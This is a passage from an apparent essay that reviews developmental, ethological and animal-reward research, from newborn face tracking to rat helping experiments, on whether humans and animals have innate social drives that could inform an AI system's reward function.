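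Human social drives would be harder than any of these cases. Inverse reinforcement learning requires knowing, or at least estimating, the agent's state. In a maze, the state is a location that a camera can record. If people have an innate reward for being admired, the relevant state is their belief about what someone else thinks of them, which an observer can only guess at. The younger the person is, the easier this guess becomes and the fewer things they might already have learned.

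## Evidence from newborns and infants

A baby in its first hour of life has had almost no chance to learn what faces lead to, so if it already treats faces differently from other things, the most likely cause is genetic. Newborn behavior comes closer than any other human evidence to separating innate drives from learned values, but it has two limits. Newborns do little besides suck, cry, and move their heads and eyes, so researchers have to infer a lot from small movements. Learning also starts before birth. According to Parenting Science's *The social world of newborns*, a fetus can hear and smell months before it is born, and it can feel the contours of its own face.

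A preference seen in newborns may have been learned in the womb. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old control a tape recorder by changing the rhythm of their sucking. One rhythm played the mother's voice and another played a different woman's. The babies shifted toward the rhythm that played their mother, so her voice was a reward. The genome cannot contain a description of one woman's voice, so the babies had presumably learned it before birth. Visual preferences are less likely to have been learned this way because a fetus sees almost nothing, and most of the evidence on newborns' social preferences is about where they look.

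### Faces in the first hour

Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes (*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, 1975). The babies turned their eyes and heads farther to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions of it or a blank. The delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks, so the babies had hardly seen a whole face. Psychologists largely ignored the result for more than a decade, partly because it seemed to conflict with experiments in which one-month-olds showed no interest in faces.

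Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the study with tighter controls in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. Morton and Johnson (1991) describe the procedure in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*. Each of 24 newborns, 37 minutes old on average, lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter, who could see only the unmarked back of a head-shaped board, moved it slowly to one side. Two judges who did not know the purpose of the study later measured the baby's movements from videotape. On average, the babies' eyes followed a face for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank head for 21. The face had a real effect, but it was small compared with the effect of having any pattern at all.

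A second experiment, with 41 newborns, tested which features of a face make babies follow it. The babies followed the face farther with their eyes than a scrambled face or three dark squares arranged as an upside-down face. The result for three squares in the positions of two eyes and a mouth was unclear, because the babies' response to them did not differ reliably from their response to any other board. Head turns did not differ between the boards. According to Morton and Johnson, the simplest hypothesis is that babies respond to three dark blobs in roughly the positions of the eyes and mouth.

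The trigger may be simpler still. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a review of how people perceive things as alive, newborns look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half than at the same patterns upside down. A detector for top-heavy patterns would work well enough for finding faces in a maternity ward. Some researchers have proposed that newborns just look at whatever their immature eyes see best, which is large, high-contrast shapes. In 1987 Kleiner tested this idea on 48 newborns about two days old, using a picture with the same contrast as a face at every scale, from coarse to fine, but with the arrangement of a lattice. The babies spent 69 percent of their looking time on the face instead of this picture, so Morton and Johnson conclude that arrangement matters. Kleiner did not draw that conclusion, and her babies showed no preference for a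 picture with the face's arrangement and the lattice's contrast. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* still calls it unclear whether newborns prefer faces as such or some simpler visual feature of them.

Very fast learning is a less likely explanation. If babies learned to prefer faces in their first minutes, older newborns should show the preference more strongly. Morton and Johnson found slight signs of the opposite. The correlation between age and preference was −0.20 among the 41 newborns and −0.50 among 20 babies on their second day.

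### A mechanism for orienting and a mechanism for learning

Morton and Johnson suspected that the testing method explained why the preference seemed to vanish at one month. Studies of older babies usually measured how long a baby looked at a still picture straight ahead, whereas the newborns had to turn to keep a moving picture in view. So they ran both kinds of test on older babies, using a motorized chair that slowly turned the baby away from the screen.

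| Age | Turning to keep a picture in view | Looking at a still picture |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | Farther for faces | Not tested |
| 5 weeks | Farther for faces | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Longest for faces |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Shortest for faces |

A single mechanism cannot easily produce this pattern. If one face preference faded and then came back, ten-week-olds should pass both tests, and if the turning test were just more sensitive, they should certainly pass it. Morton and Johnson therefore proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC, named after "conspecific" (a member of the same species), contains rough information about how the parts of a face are arranged and directs a newborn's attention toward anything that fits. CONLERN learns what particular faces look like. Morton and Johnson place CONSPEC mostly below the cortex and suggest that the maturing cortex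 begins to suppress it in the second or third month.

In the simplest version of Morton and Johnson's theory, the two mechanisms are not directly connected. CONSPEC points the eyes at faces, and an ordinary learning system becomes expert in faces because the infant sees so many of them. Morton and Johnson also consider a version in which CONSPEC sends a "learn now" signal whenever a face appears. That is close to Byrnes's idea of a brainstem detector that trains a short-term predictor. It would let the genome avoid the symbol grounding problem, because the fixed circuit would only have to react to three blobs, and learning could attach the concept of "mother" to them.

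### Direct gaze and living movement

Newborns also seem to be sensitive to where a face is looking. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002), Farroni, Csibra and colleagues showed faces with direct and averted gaze to babies two to five days old, who looked more at those with direct gaze. A second experiment recorded electrical activity from the brains of four-month-olds and found stronger processing of faces with direct gaze. This is relevant to Byrnes's theory because he gives eye contact a part in Approval Reward.

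Babies who prefer a direct gaze might be responding to symmetry, because eyes that look straight ahead are more symmetrical. Guellaï (2020), in *Premises of social cognition*, tried to rule this out. Thirty-two newborns, in two groups, watched videos of a person talking who either looked at them or had a "faraway" gaze. When shown photographs afterward, the babies looked longer at the person from the video than at a new person, but only if the person in the video had looked at them. Symmetry is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the groups were small. The preference also changes with age in ways that nobody has explained well. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* found that four-month-olds at high risk for autism preferred direct gaze, while low-risk infants did not. Most of the high-risk infants with this preference had not shown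 it at birth.

Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, tested two-day-olds with point-light animations, in which a few moving dots mark the joints of an otherwise invisible animal. The animal was a walking hen, which the babies had never seen before. They could tell the hen's motion from non-biological motion, and they looked longer at an upright hen than at an upside-down one. When shown both kinds of motion, they looked at the hen about two-thirds of the time, according to National Geographic's *newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*. However, *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that newborns show no preference between a normal point-light walker and one with its dots scrambled. Newborns seem to respond to how the individual dots move rather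 than to the shape of a body.

Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) got the opposite result in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*. People slow down in a regular way when they move through a tight curve. Méary and colleagues showed four-day-olds one dot that obeyed this rule and another that broke it, and the babies looked longer at the second. The researchers suggest that the unnatural motion violated the babies' expectations, whereas Simion and colleagues had taken longer looking at natural motion as a sign of attraction. The displays differed, so both interpretations could be right. But if longer looking can mean either attraction or surprise, it is weak evidence for a reward.

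### Why looking does not establish reward

Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly. Their eyes jump to catch up once it has drifted about 10 degrees to one side. Morton and Johnson therefore describe the babies' tracking as repeated orienting. A reflex that jerked the eyes toward top-heavy patterns, such as faces, would produce the same tracking even in a baby that got no reward from faces. Morton and Johnson say in a footnote that by "preference" they do not mean "motivated interest".

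Two of their other results support the same conclusion. A checkerboard designed to suit newborns' eyesight drew a far greater orienting response than the drawn face did, though evolution presumably didn't give us a drive to seek out checkerboards. Of the 15 babies aged 19 weeks, 12 looked less at the still face than at each of the other three pictures. If looking time measured reward, a face would have become less rewarding than a jumble of its own parts. Morton and Johnson suspect that the drawing had become boring, and in a further experiment, babies of about this age preferred the face again when its features moved.

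Early infant research used small samples. Larger samples make it more certain that babies look longer at some things than at others, but they do not show why. The ManyBabies Consortium, founded in 2015, repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish these.

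A better test of reward is whether a baby will learn an arbitrary action to get something, as DeCasper and Fifer's babies did. A reward should strengthen whatever action produced it, whereas an orienting reflex moves the eyes in a fixed way. In 1968 Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese tested this with newly hatched chicks and ducklings. The birds learned to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light, before they had become attached to any object. The newborn studies of faces, gaze and biological motion did not test whether babies would learn an action to see these things. They provide good evidence for built-in rules about attention, which could matter a great deal because they affect what a baby learns about. But a specification would have to list these rules separately from rewards.

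### Helpers and hinderers

Babies of about six months can reach for things, which comes a little closer to showing what they want. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes. It tried and failed to climb a hill, and then one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants the two that had pushed it, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Some researchers took this as a sign that moral evaluation has innate roots.

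Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The largest test was the fourth ManyBabies study, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 laboratories tested about a thousand infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About half of those with usable data chose the helper, as expected by chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in this hill experiment is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or does not exist.

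In defense of the original finding, McMillan and colleagues, who include Hamlin, say it is hard to tell whether the null result reflects infants' minds, the particular procedure or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find that infants looked more at helpers in a scene about a ball. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each infant only one forced choice.

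These are fair points about method, and infants may still notice who helped. But they give less support to the idea of an innate reward. If infants look at helpers but don't reach for them, the evidence for a drive again depends on looking time, which has its own problems. An eleven-month-old has also been helped by other people for almost a year, and could have learned that helpful people are good to be near.

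The first ManyBabies study, run in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults in most cultures use with babies. The recordings were in North American English, and the preference was stronger in infants growing up with that dialect than in infants learning other languages. So one of the most reliable social preferences in infancy depends partly on experience.

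### Newborn imitation

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or pushed out their lips. Babies cannot see their own faces, so a newborn that imitates must have some built-in way to match what it sees with what it feels in its own face. An innate circuit that translated another person's smile into the baby's own smile would give social drives a route to other people's feelings, which would make the symbol grounding problem easier to solve.

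*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants saw 11 models, of which nine were social gestures and two were non-social. Many earlier studies had used only a few gestures, which can make excitement look like imitation, because a baby that sticks out its tongue whenever it is excited will do so more for an interesting gesture than for a dull one. Oostenbroek and colleagues also found apparent imitation when they used only some of their comparisons, but it disappeared when they used all of them, because babies were as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers said that the idea of innate imitation modules "should be modified or abandoned altogether" and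 that imitation probably emerges from about six months. *Imitation* (Heyes, 2016), a commentary published with the study, concludes that people learn to imitate.

In a 2017 response, Meltzoff and colleagues criticized the procedure, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the infants did imitate tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that reanalysis statistically liberal and post hoc. It also reports that babies who seemed to imitate more did not go on to differ from the others in their early social behavior. Even if newborns do imitate tongue protrusion, that single gesture could be a reflex. The case for a general ability to match faces depended on babies copying several gestures. The dispute also slightly weakens the case for CONSPEC, since Morton and Johnson cited newborn imitation as one of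 their reasons for doubting that babies need to learn about faces.

### Animals with no visual experience

Researchers may not raise a child in darkness to test its response to the first face it sees, but they can run this kind of experiment with chicks, which walk soon after hatching and can approach what they like. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched and kept chicks in the dark, then showed them point-light animations. On this first exposure, the chicks approached a walking hen in preference to dots moving randomly or as a rigid block. They also approached the motion of a cat, a potential predator. Like human newborns, they showed no preference between a walking hen and a scrambled one.

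Innate preferences are often this imprecise. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that chicks without experience approach the stuffed head of a hen, but also that of a duck or a polecat. Japanese macaques that have never seen a face look equally at human and monkey faces, and more at either than at objects. Some innate preferences are more specific. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed chicks with no visual experience two point-light hens, either face to face or back to back. Female chicks preferred the pair that faced each other, and males showed no preference. The researchers had expected a difference between the sexes because male chickens are less motivated to seek company.

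A chick with such a rough preference can still become attached to one particular hen, through imprinting. Byrnes has sketched a way this could work in geese, while warning that he knows little about their behavior. In his sketch, a simple detector in the brainstem fires at anything roughly like a mother. For a few hours after hatching, it trains a predictor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the training stops permanently, and the predictor's output becomes the basis of a reward for staying close. The genome doesn't need to contain a description of the individual mother, and the sketch explains why a gosling can imprint on a boot. Byrnes concedes that a predictor that no longer updates might gradually lose track of the mother, because the gosling's visual system keeps learning.

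Justin Wood and Samantha Wood, psychologists at Indiana University, have automated controlled rearing. They raise chicks in chambers where screens supply nearly everything the chicks see and cameras record them day and night. Their group also trains artificial agents in virtual copies of the chambers. Each agent has a simulated body and a neural network that learns from a reward the researchers choose. The researchers give the agents the same experience and tests as the chicks to check whether a candidate reward, combined with learning, leads to the chicks' behavior. The worm and mouse studies did not model learning in this way.

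A preference for familiar companions can develop without a social reward. In 2024 McGraw, Lee and Wood, from the same research group, raised artificial fish in virtual tanks. The fish were rewarded only for curiosity, meaning for encountering things they could not yet predict, but they still came to swim together and to prefer members of their own group over strangers. Real fish may well have a social reward, but we can't infer one just because fish that grew up together like to stay together. The chicks raised in the dark are better evidence of something innate because they showed their preference before they had seen anything to learn from.

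### Fear of strangers

Many babies who were happy with anyone at three months become wary of unfamiliar adults in the second half of their first year. This wariness is a useful test case because either a dedicated circuit or general learning can explain it.

Byrnes has sketched the circuit, though he doesn't feel sure that humans have it. The brainstem detects an adult from simple cues of sight, sound and smell, and by default this causes fear. But the brainstem also receives predictions from learned parts of the brain, and if they predict safety and comfort, it goes along with them. A simple version of the rule would be:

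fear = signs of an adult × (1 − predicted safety)

Suppose a stranger picks up a baby whose predicted safety is 0, so the baby's fear is at its maximum of 1. If an hour of friendly play makes the visitor familiar and raises predicted safety to 0.7, fear falls to 0.3.

A reader of Byrnes's series has suggested an explanation that needs no such circuit. Babies gradually learn that balls fall and chairs stay put, but people move for reasons a baby can't see. Since a new person might do anything, the baby expects both good and bad from them and feels uneasy. With experience, it learns to sort people into friends and foes. This account predicts that younger babies take longer than older children to trust someone new, and that a child's general sensitivity to threat and reward will affect the child's shyness.

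The circuit and learning accounts both have trouble with the timing. Under Byrnes's rule, a newborn should be terrified of its own mother, because it has learned no predictions of safety. People are also least predictable to the youngest babies, yet these babies don't seem bothered. The circuit account must therefore assume that the circuit matures late, and the learning account that a baby must first work out what a person is.

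Other evidence is divided. Jeanne Brooks and Michael Lewis reported in 1976 that infants reacted more warmly to unfamiliar children than to unfamiliar adults. This favors a circuit that responds to adults, because a small child is hardly more predictable than an adult. Megan Gunnar found in 1978 that one-year-old boys were less afraid of a noisy toy monkey when they could set it off themselves. That result doesn't involve a detector for adults, and it suggests that babies fear what they can't control. Both mechanisms could operate in the same baby.

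Animal experiments can test whether a social fear can appear late without learning. In 1966 Gene Sackett raised rhesus monkeys alone from birth and showed them pictures, some of which they could display by touching a lever. At about two and a half months, pictures of a threatening adult monkey began to disturb them, although no monkey had ever threatened them. They also touched the lever for those pictures less often, which is better evidence of a negative reward than looking away. So a fear that appears late may still be built in. However, Sackett's monkeys were reacting to a threatening expression, whereas the strangers who frighten babies are often smiling.

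## Evidence from animal behavior

In the 1930s, biologists were describing instincts from behavior alone, decades before anyone could record from the relevant cells in an active animal. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded this field, called ethology, could raise an animal in isolation and then show it any dummy they chose. Their method is good at finding what triggers an instinct, but it doesn't show whether the animal finds anything rewarding. Psychologists working mostly with rats later developed tests for that.

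### Sign stimuli and fixed action patterns

In spring a male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, develops a red belly, claims a territory and attacks males that enter it. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes putting models into more than 20 of these territories. Crude models with a red underside provoked much fiercer attacks than lifelike ones without red. A male that was raised in isolation and had never seen another stickleback responded the same way. A robin holding a territory will also attack a bare tuft of red feathers but ignore a stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown.

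Tinbergen called the few features that trigger a behavior sign stimuli, and the nervous mechanism that responds to them the innate releasing mechanism. He did not know which cells were involved, but he could describe what the mechanism did, sometimes quite exactly. For example, a model with a red back provoked far less fighting than one with a red belly, so the trigger is red in a particular position.

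Tinbergen also worked out how triggers combine. A male grayling butterfly chases females that are dark, fluttering and close. A model that fell short in one of these respects attracted fewer males, but Tinbergen could compensate by improving it in any other. He called this heterogeneous summation and drew it as a stack, with the animal's internal motivation at the bottom and each external stimulus on top. The animal responds if the stack reaches a threshold.

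Suppose, with invented numbers, that a female stickleback mates when her motivation plus the stimuli from the male total at least 10. The male's zigzag dance contributes 4 and his red belly contributes 3. A female with a motivation of 7 mates even without the red, because her total drops only from 14 to 11. If her motivation is 5, losing the red lowers her total from 12 to 9, and she doesn't mate. Leiner, an earlier researcher, had seen females mate under red light, which hides the male's color, and concluded that the red belly had no function. Tinbergen replied that Leiner's females were probably too eager for the loss of one stimulus to matter. An experimenter has to test an animal near its threshold to find out what it responds to.

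This is evidence about how triggers and inner states combine, the third of the six levels of detail. Despite the term "summation", it doesn't clearly show that the stimuli add rather than multiply. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, so a better stimulus could make up for a worse one under either rule. The two rules differ clearly only when one factor is missing altogether. Tinbergen mentions that an isolated female eventually spawns with no male present, which favors addition, at least for spawning.

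Ethologists described the response as carefully as the trigger. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back with its beak. If someone removes the egg halfway, the goose keeps drawing its head back as if the egg were still there, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen*. The goose will also try to retrieve a golf ball or a doorknob. Lorenz and Tinbergen called such a stereotyped movement a fixed action pattern. Longer sequences can consist of several of these, each with its own trigger. A bee-hunting wasp hovers downwind of anything the size of a bee, leaps at it only if it smells like a bee, and stings only after a further cue, probably touch. The wasp can smell a bee from a meter away, but while searching it ignores the smell of a hidden bee five centimeters away, so an animal that doesn't respond to a cue may still perceive it.

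### The gull chick's peck

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks hatched in an incubator had the same preference.

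Tinbergen then tested chicks with cardboard heads that had patches of different colors and in different positions. Textbooks usually report that the chicks pecked most at red, and Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* calls the red dot necessary for pecking. But Tinbergen's first published data, from 1948, showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one. He later attributed this to his mistake of showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for the chicks' losing interest in it. According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden, where ten Cate compared them with the published accounts. Later accounts differed more from the original data, and Tinbergen eventually described an experiment that he had never carried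 out.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) have since done the missing experiment, in *Tinbergen revisited*. When they copied the original design with replicas of the models, red again did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the other models stayed the same. So Tinbergen's correction was roughly right, although he had no data to justify it. It is also easy to get a specification wrong, because the number of pecks depends on what the chick has recently seen as well as on its built-in preference.

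In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip triggered pecking even better than a parent's head. Ethologists call such an exaggerated dummy a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembles the bill as a crouching chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this explanation on a related species and found little support for it. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red spot also prefer exaggerated dummies. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the rod appeals to chicks' food preferences, since they also chose food that was red, thin or striped, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

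Experiments with dummies help separate a drive's function from its trigger. Describing the drive as "peck at a parent's bill" gets the function right but the trigger wrong. However, responses to dummies are evidence of an innate trigger only if the animal is inexperienced, because learning can also shape preferences. Animals trained to choose one stimulus over another often come to prefer an exaggerated version of the rewarded one, an effect psychologists call peak shift. Ross-Smith's chicks also adjusted their pecking quickly with experience.

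### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

Lorenz and Tinbergen counted a behavior as innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, and developed fully in animals raised alone with no chance to practice. The main test was the deprivation experiment. For example, a songbird raised without hearing its own species might still sing the species' song the following spring.

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), he objected that a deprivation experiment shows only that an animal doesn't need the particular experience it has missed. An animal raised alone can still learn from its own body and surroundings. One of Lehrman's examples was pecking in domestic chicks. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched embryos through the eggshell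 and suggested that the heartbeat, by rocking the head, starts to shape the movement well before hatching. Lehrman concluded that behavior patterns are not ready-made in the genes but develop step by step from the animal's existing state.

A later experiment on ducklings illustrates this better than any of Lehrman's examples. Ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer their own species' maternal call, a social preference that looks innate. Gilbert Gottlieb muted some embryos in the egg and isolated them so that they heard neither themselves nor their siblings. After hatching, they did not reliably prefer their species' call. The preference depended in part on hearing duckling peeps, which nobody had thought of as experience.

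Lorenz and Tinbergen responded differently. By 1963 Tinbergen accepted that a deprivation experiment can show only which influences do not matter, and he called the label "innate" harmful to research. In 1965 Lorenz applied the label to information instead of behavior. People get calluses where their skin rubs, but ostriches hatch with calluses in the right places. In the ostrich, the fit between callus and ground comes from natural selection acting on the genome. On this view, a trait is innate to the extent that inherited information explains why it suits the animal's environment. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* notes that he never gave up a strong division between the innate and the learned.

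Lorenz's reply preserves the idea of a built-in reward, but Lehrman's criticism still matters in practice, because a drive may depend on experience that every normal animal gets. The chicks that preferred a walking hen after hatching in darkness had no experience of sight, but they did have experience of sound, touch and movement. A machine given the duckling's rule without the peeping would have only part of what makes the rule work.

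### Telling a reward from a reflex

Most of the ethologists' experiments measured reactions, so they have the same weakness as the studies of where newborns look. A stickleback that attacks red may not find attacking rewarding. Three kinds of test help tell a reward from a reflex.

The most direct test for a drive is whether an animal will work for access to something. In 1963 Travis Thompson reported that male Siamese fighting fish would learn an arbitrary response to see their own reflection, which they treat as a rival. A sight that triggers a fight can therefore also be a reward, which few people would have guessed from watching the fish fight. Mother rats reflexively carry stray pups to the nest, but William Wilsoncroft found in 1969 that they would also press a bar hundreds of times to have more pups delivered, which is not part of any retrieval reflex.

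In a place preference test, an animal encounters something in one compartment but not in another, and later chooses between the two when both are empty. Mattson and colleagues reported in 2001 that, about a week after giving birth, most mother rats chose a compartment where they had been with pups over one where they had received cocaine. Because the pups were absent during the choice, the mothers could not simply have been reacting to their smell or cries.

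Devaluation tests what an animal is working for. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, feeds the rat until it is full, and then tests it with the lever disconnected. If the rat presses less than before, it was pressing for the food, but if it presses just as much, it may be pressing only out of habit.

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
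| Working for access | A fixed reaction to the stimulus | Whether the animal learned to value the stimulus |
| Place preference | A reaction that requires the stimulus to be present | Whether the animal wants the stimulus or relief from something, such as being alone |
| Devaluation | A habit that ignores the outcome | Whether the outcome's value was built in |

These tests can distinguish an innate reward from a learned value only if the animal is inexperienced, like the newly hatched chicks that stepped on a pedal to see a flashing light.

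### Salt

Changing an animal's bodily state can reveal more of a built-in rule. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to hate a metal stick that came out of the wall with a sound, eight seconds before a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon shrank from the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. None had ever been short of salt. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that make the body behave as if it were severely deprived of salt, and brought out the stick again without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

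Everything the rats had learned about the stick was bad, so a learned value should have kept them away. They had never tasted salt while needing it, and they got none during the test that could have changed their minds. The most natural explanation is that the rat's brain has a built-in rule that makes salt good when the body lacks it, and that the rule can act on the mere expectation of salt. A simple version would be:

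reward = expected salt × (need − 0.5)

If expected salt is 10, the formula gives −5 for a rat with a need of 0 and +5 for a rat with a need of 1. The experiment supports the change of sign but not this specific formula. A switch that flipped at some level of need would fit just as well, because the experiment tested rats in only two states. Testing them at more levels of deprivation would narrow the choice without requiring any knowledge of the cells involved.

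In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that appears to contradict it. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty, with both the lever and the chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever. Rats clearly have an innate drive to drink when thirsty, though this result, taken alone, might suggest otherwise.

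Byrnes explains this by saying that the built-in circuits predict only a very short time ahead. In the salt experiment the taste followed immediately, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. Some of Balleine's results fit this explanation. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever, but often didn't open the flap to get the food. The smell of food at the flap might explain that, although a later experiment also found that a change in bodily state affected actions close to the reward more than distant ones. An animal can therefore fail a devaluation test even though it has the drive that researchers are trying to infer. Byrnes warns that it is hard to work out the algorithm behind such results without starting from a good theory.

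### Helping in rats

Salt and thirst concern the rat's own body. It is harder to tell whether a rat finds anything about another rat's welfare rewarding. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a clear tube, whose door only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy.

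Bartal and colleagues (2014) then tested whom rats would help. White rats freed strangers of their own strain but mostly left black-and-white strangers trapped. After sharing a cage with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, they also freed strangers of that strain. White rats raised from birth among black-and-white rats helped strangers of that strain but not their own. So experience, rather than a fixed preference for its own strain, determines which strangers a rat helps. Rats may have a built-in rule for learning whom to help, as in imprinting.

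Opening the door could reward the free rat in several ways. It ends any alarm calls from the trapped rat and gives the free rat a companion. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that desire for company explains the behavior, after finding that rats were less willing to open the door when the freed rat went into a separate chamber. Bartal's group had found that rats kept opening the door under similar conditions, but those rats had already learned to open it when doing so led to contact.

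Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) gave rats a choice that involved no distress or contact. Two rats ran in neighboring mazes, and one controlled the doors for both. It could go to one side to get food only for itself, or to the other to get food for both. Its own meal was the same either way, yet the deciding rats chose food for both on around 70 percent of trials. They did so only when the partner could show that it was trying to reach the food and then got it.

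Concern for the partner would explain this, because a rat can't care about a wish it doesn't know about. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests a simpler explanation for both helping experiments. Perhaps rats squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and hearing that squeak is a primary reward. The helper would then not need to know how the other rat feels.

Studies of rats give the suggestion some support. Rats make chirps at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play or expect food. In 2008 Jeffrey Burgdorf and colleagues found that rats would work to hear recordings of some of these chirps and avoided recordings of lower-pitched alarm calls. A 2022 study from Márquez's group found that dominant rats were more generous to subordinate partners that chirped more, though the partner's posture and movement gave the dominant rat more information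 from trial to trial. Rats might also learn to value the chirps, because a rat hears its own chirps whenever it is enjoying itself.

The obvious experiment is to separate the chirp from the benefit to the partner. One side of the maze would feed a partner that the experimenters have made unable to chirp, and the other would play a recorded chirp while the partner gets nothing. A rat should choose the recording if it wants chirps and the silent partner if it wants its partner fed. But a rat that chose the silent partner could still be following a similar rule about posture or eager movement, and experimenters could go on removing such cues for a long time.

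A better test would use a cue whose meaning the helper could know only from its own experience. Researchers could teach some rats that a blue light means food and others that it means nothing. They would then give each rat a lever that turns on the light inside a closed box. In some trials the rat would first watch a companion enter the box, but would be unable to see, hear or smell it once the box was closed. If the rats that associate the light with food press more when the box holds a companion than when it is empty, a reward for squeaks or postures could not explain the difference. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because rats may care about companions but be unable to work out what is happening inside the box.

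### Catalogues of drives

The best-known attempt to list all the built-in systems is by Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who spent decades electrically stimulating deep regions of animals' brains and watching what the animals did. He named seven systems, in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PLAY and PANIC (also called GRIEF), which makes separated young cry. He also tested whether the animals would work to turn the stimulation on or off, so his evidence covers reward as well as reaction. But a name like CARE belongs mostly to the first level of detail, because it is a claim that a drive exists and doesn't specify which sights and sounds trigger the drive or how much each one is worth.

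The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that such categories exist in nature. A threatened rat may freeze, run or attack, depending on how close the danger is and whether it can escape, and these responses involve different circuits. In her view, calling them all fear groups them by a human concept. If stimulating a brain region causes an attack, the region can produce an attack, but calling it "rage" adds an interpretation. Panksepp's defenders can point out that similar stimulation has similar effects in many mammals and that the animals clearly like or dislike it. Byrnes accepts part of Barrett's objection, since he warns that emotion words never correspond perfectly to brainstem signals. This part of the dispute matters less for writing a reward function, because the program depends on the triggers and rewards, whatever the programmer calls them.

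*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, applied Panksepp's work to AI safety. It proposed that human values consist of values shared by mammals, extended by human cognition and thousands of years of cultural history. An AI system could begin with the mammalian part, which is older and simpler than anything in moral philosophy. In a later paper with Adam Safron, Sarma and Hay called for replicating the main findings of Panksepp's branch of neuroscience before anyone builds on them. Mineault and colleagues also list comparisons between species among the ways to infer the brain's reward functions. A designer would still have to choose among the shared mammalian values, because mammals share RAGE as much as CARE, and the rat experiments suggest that even helping extends only to certain others.

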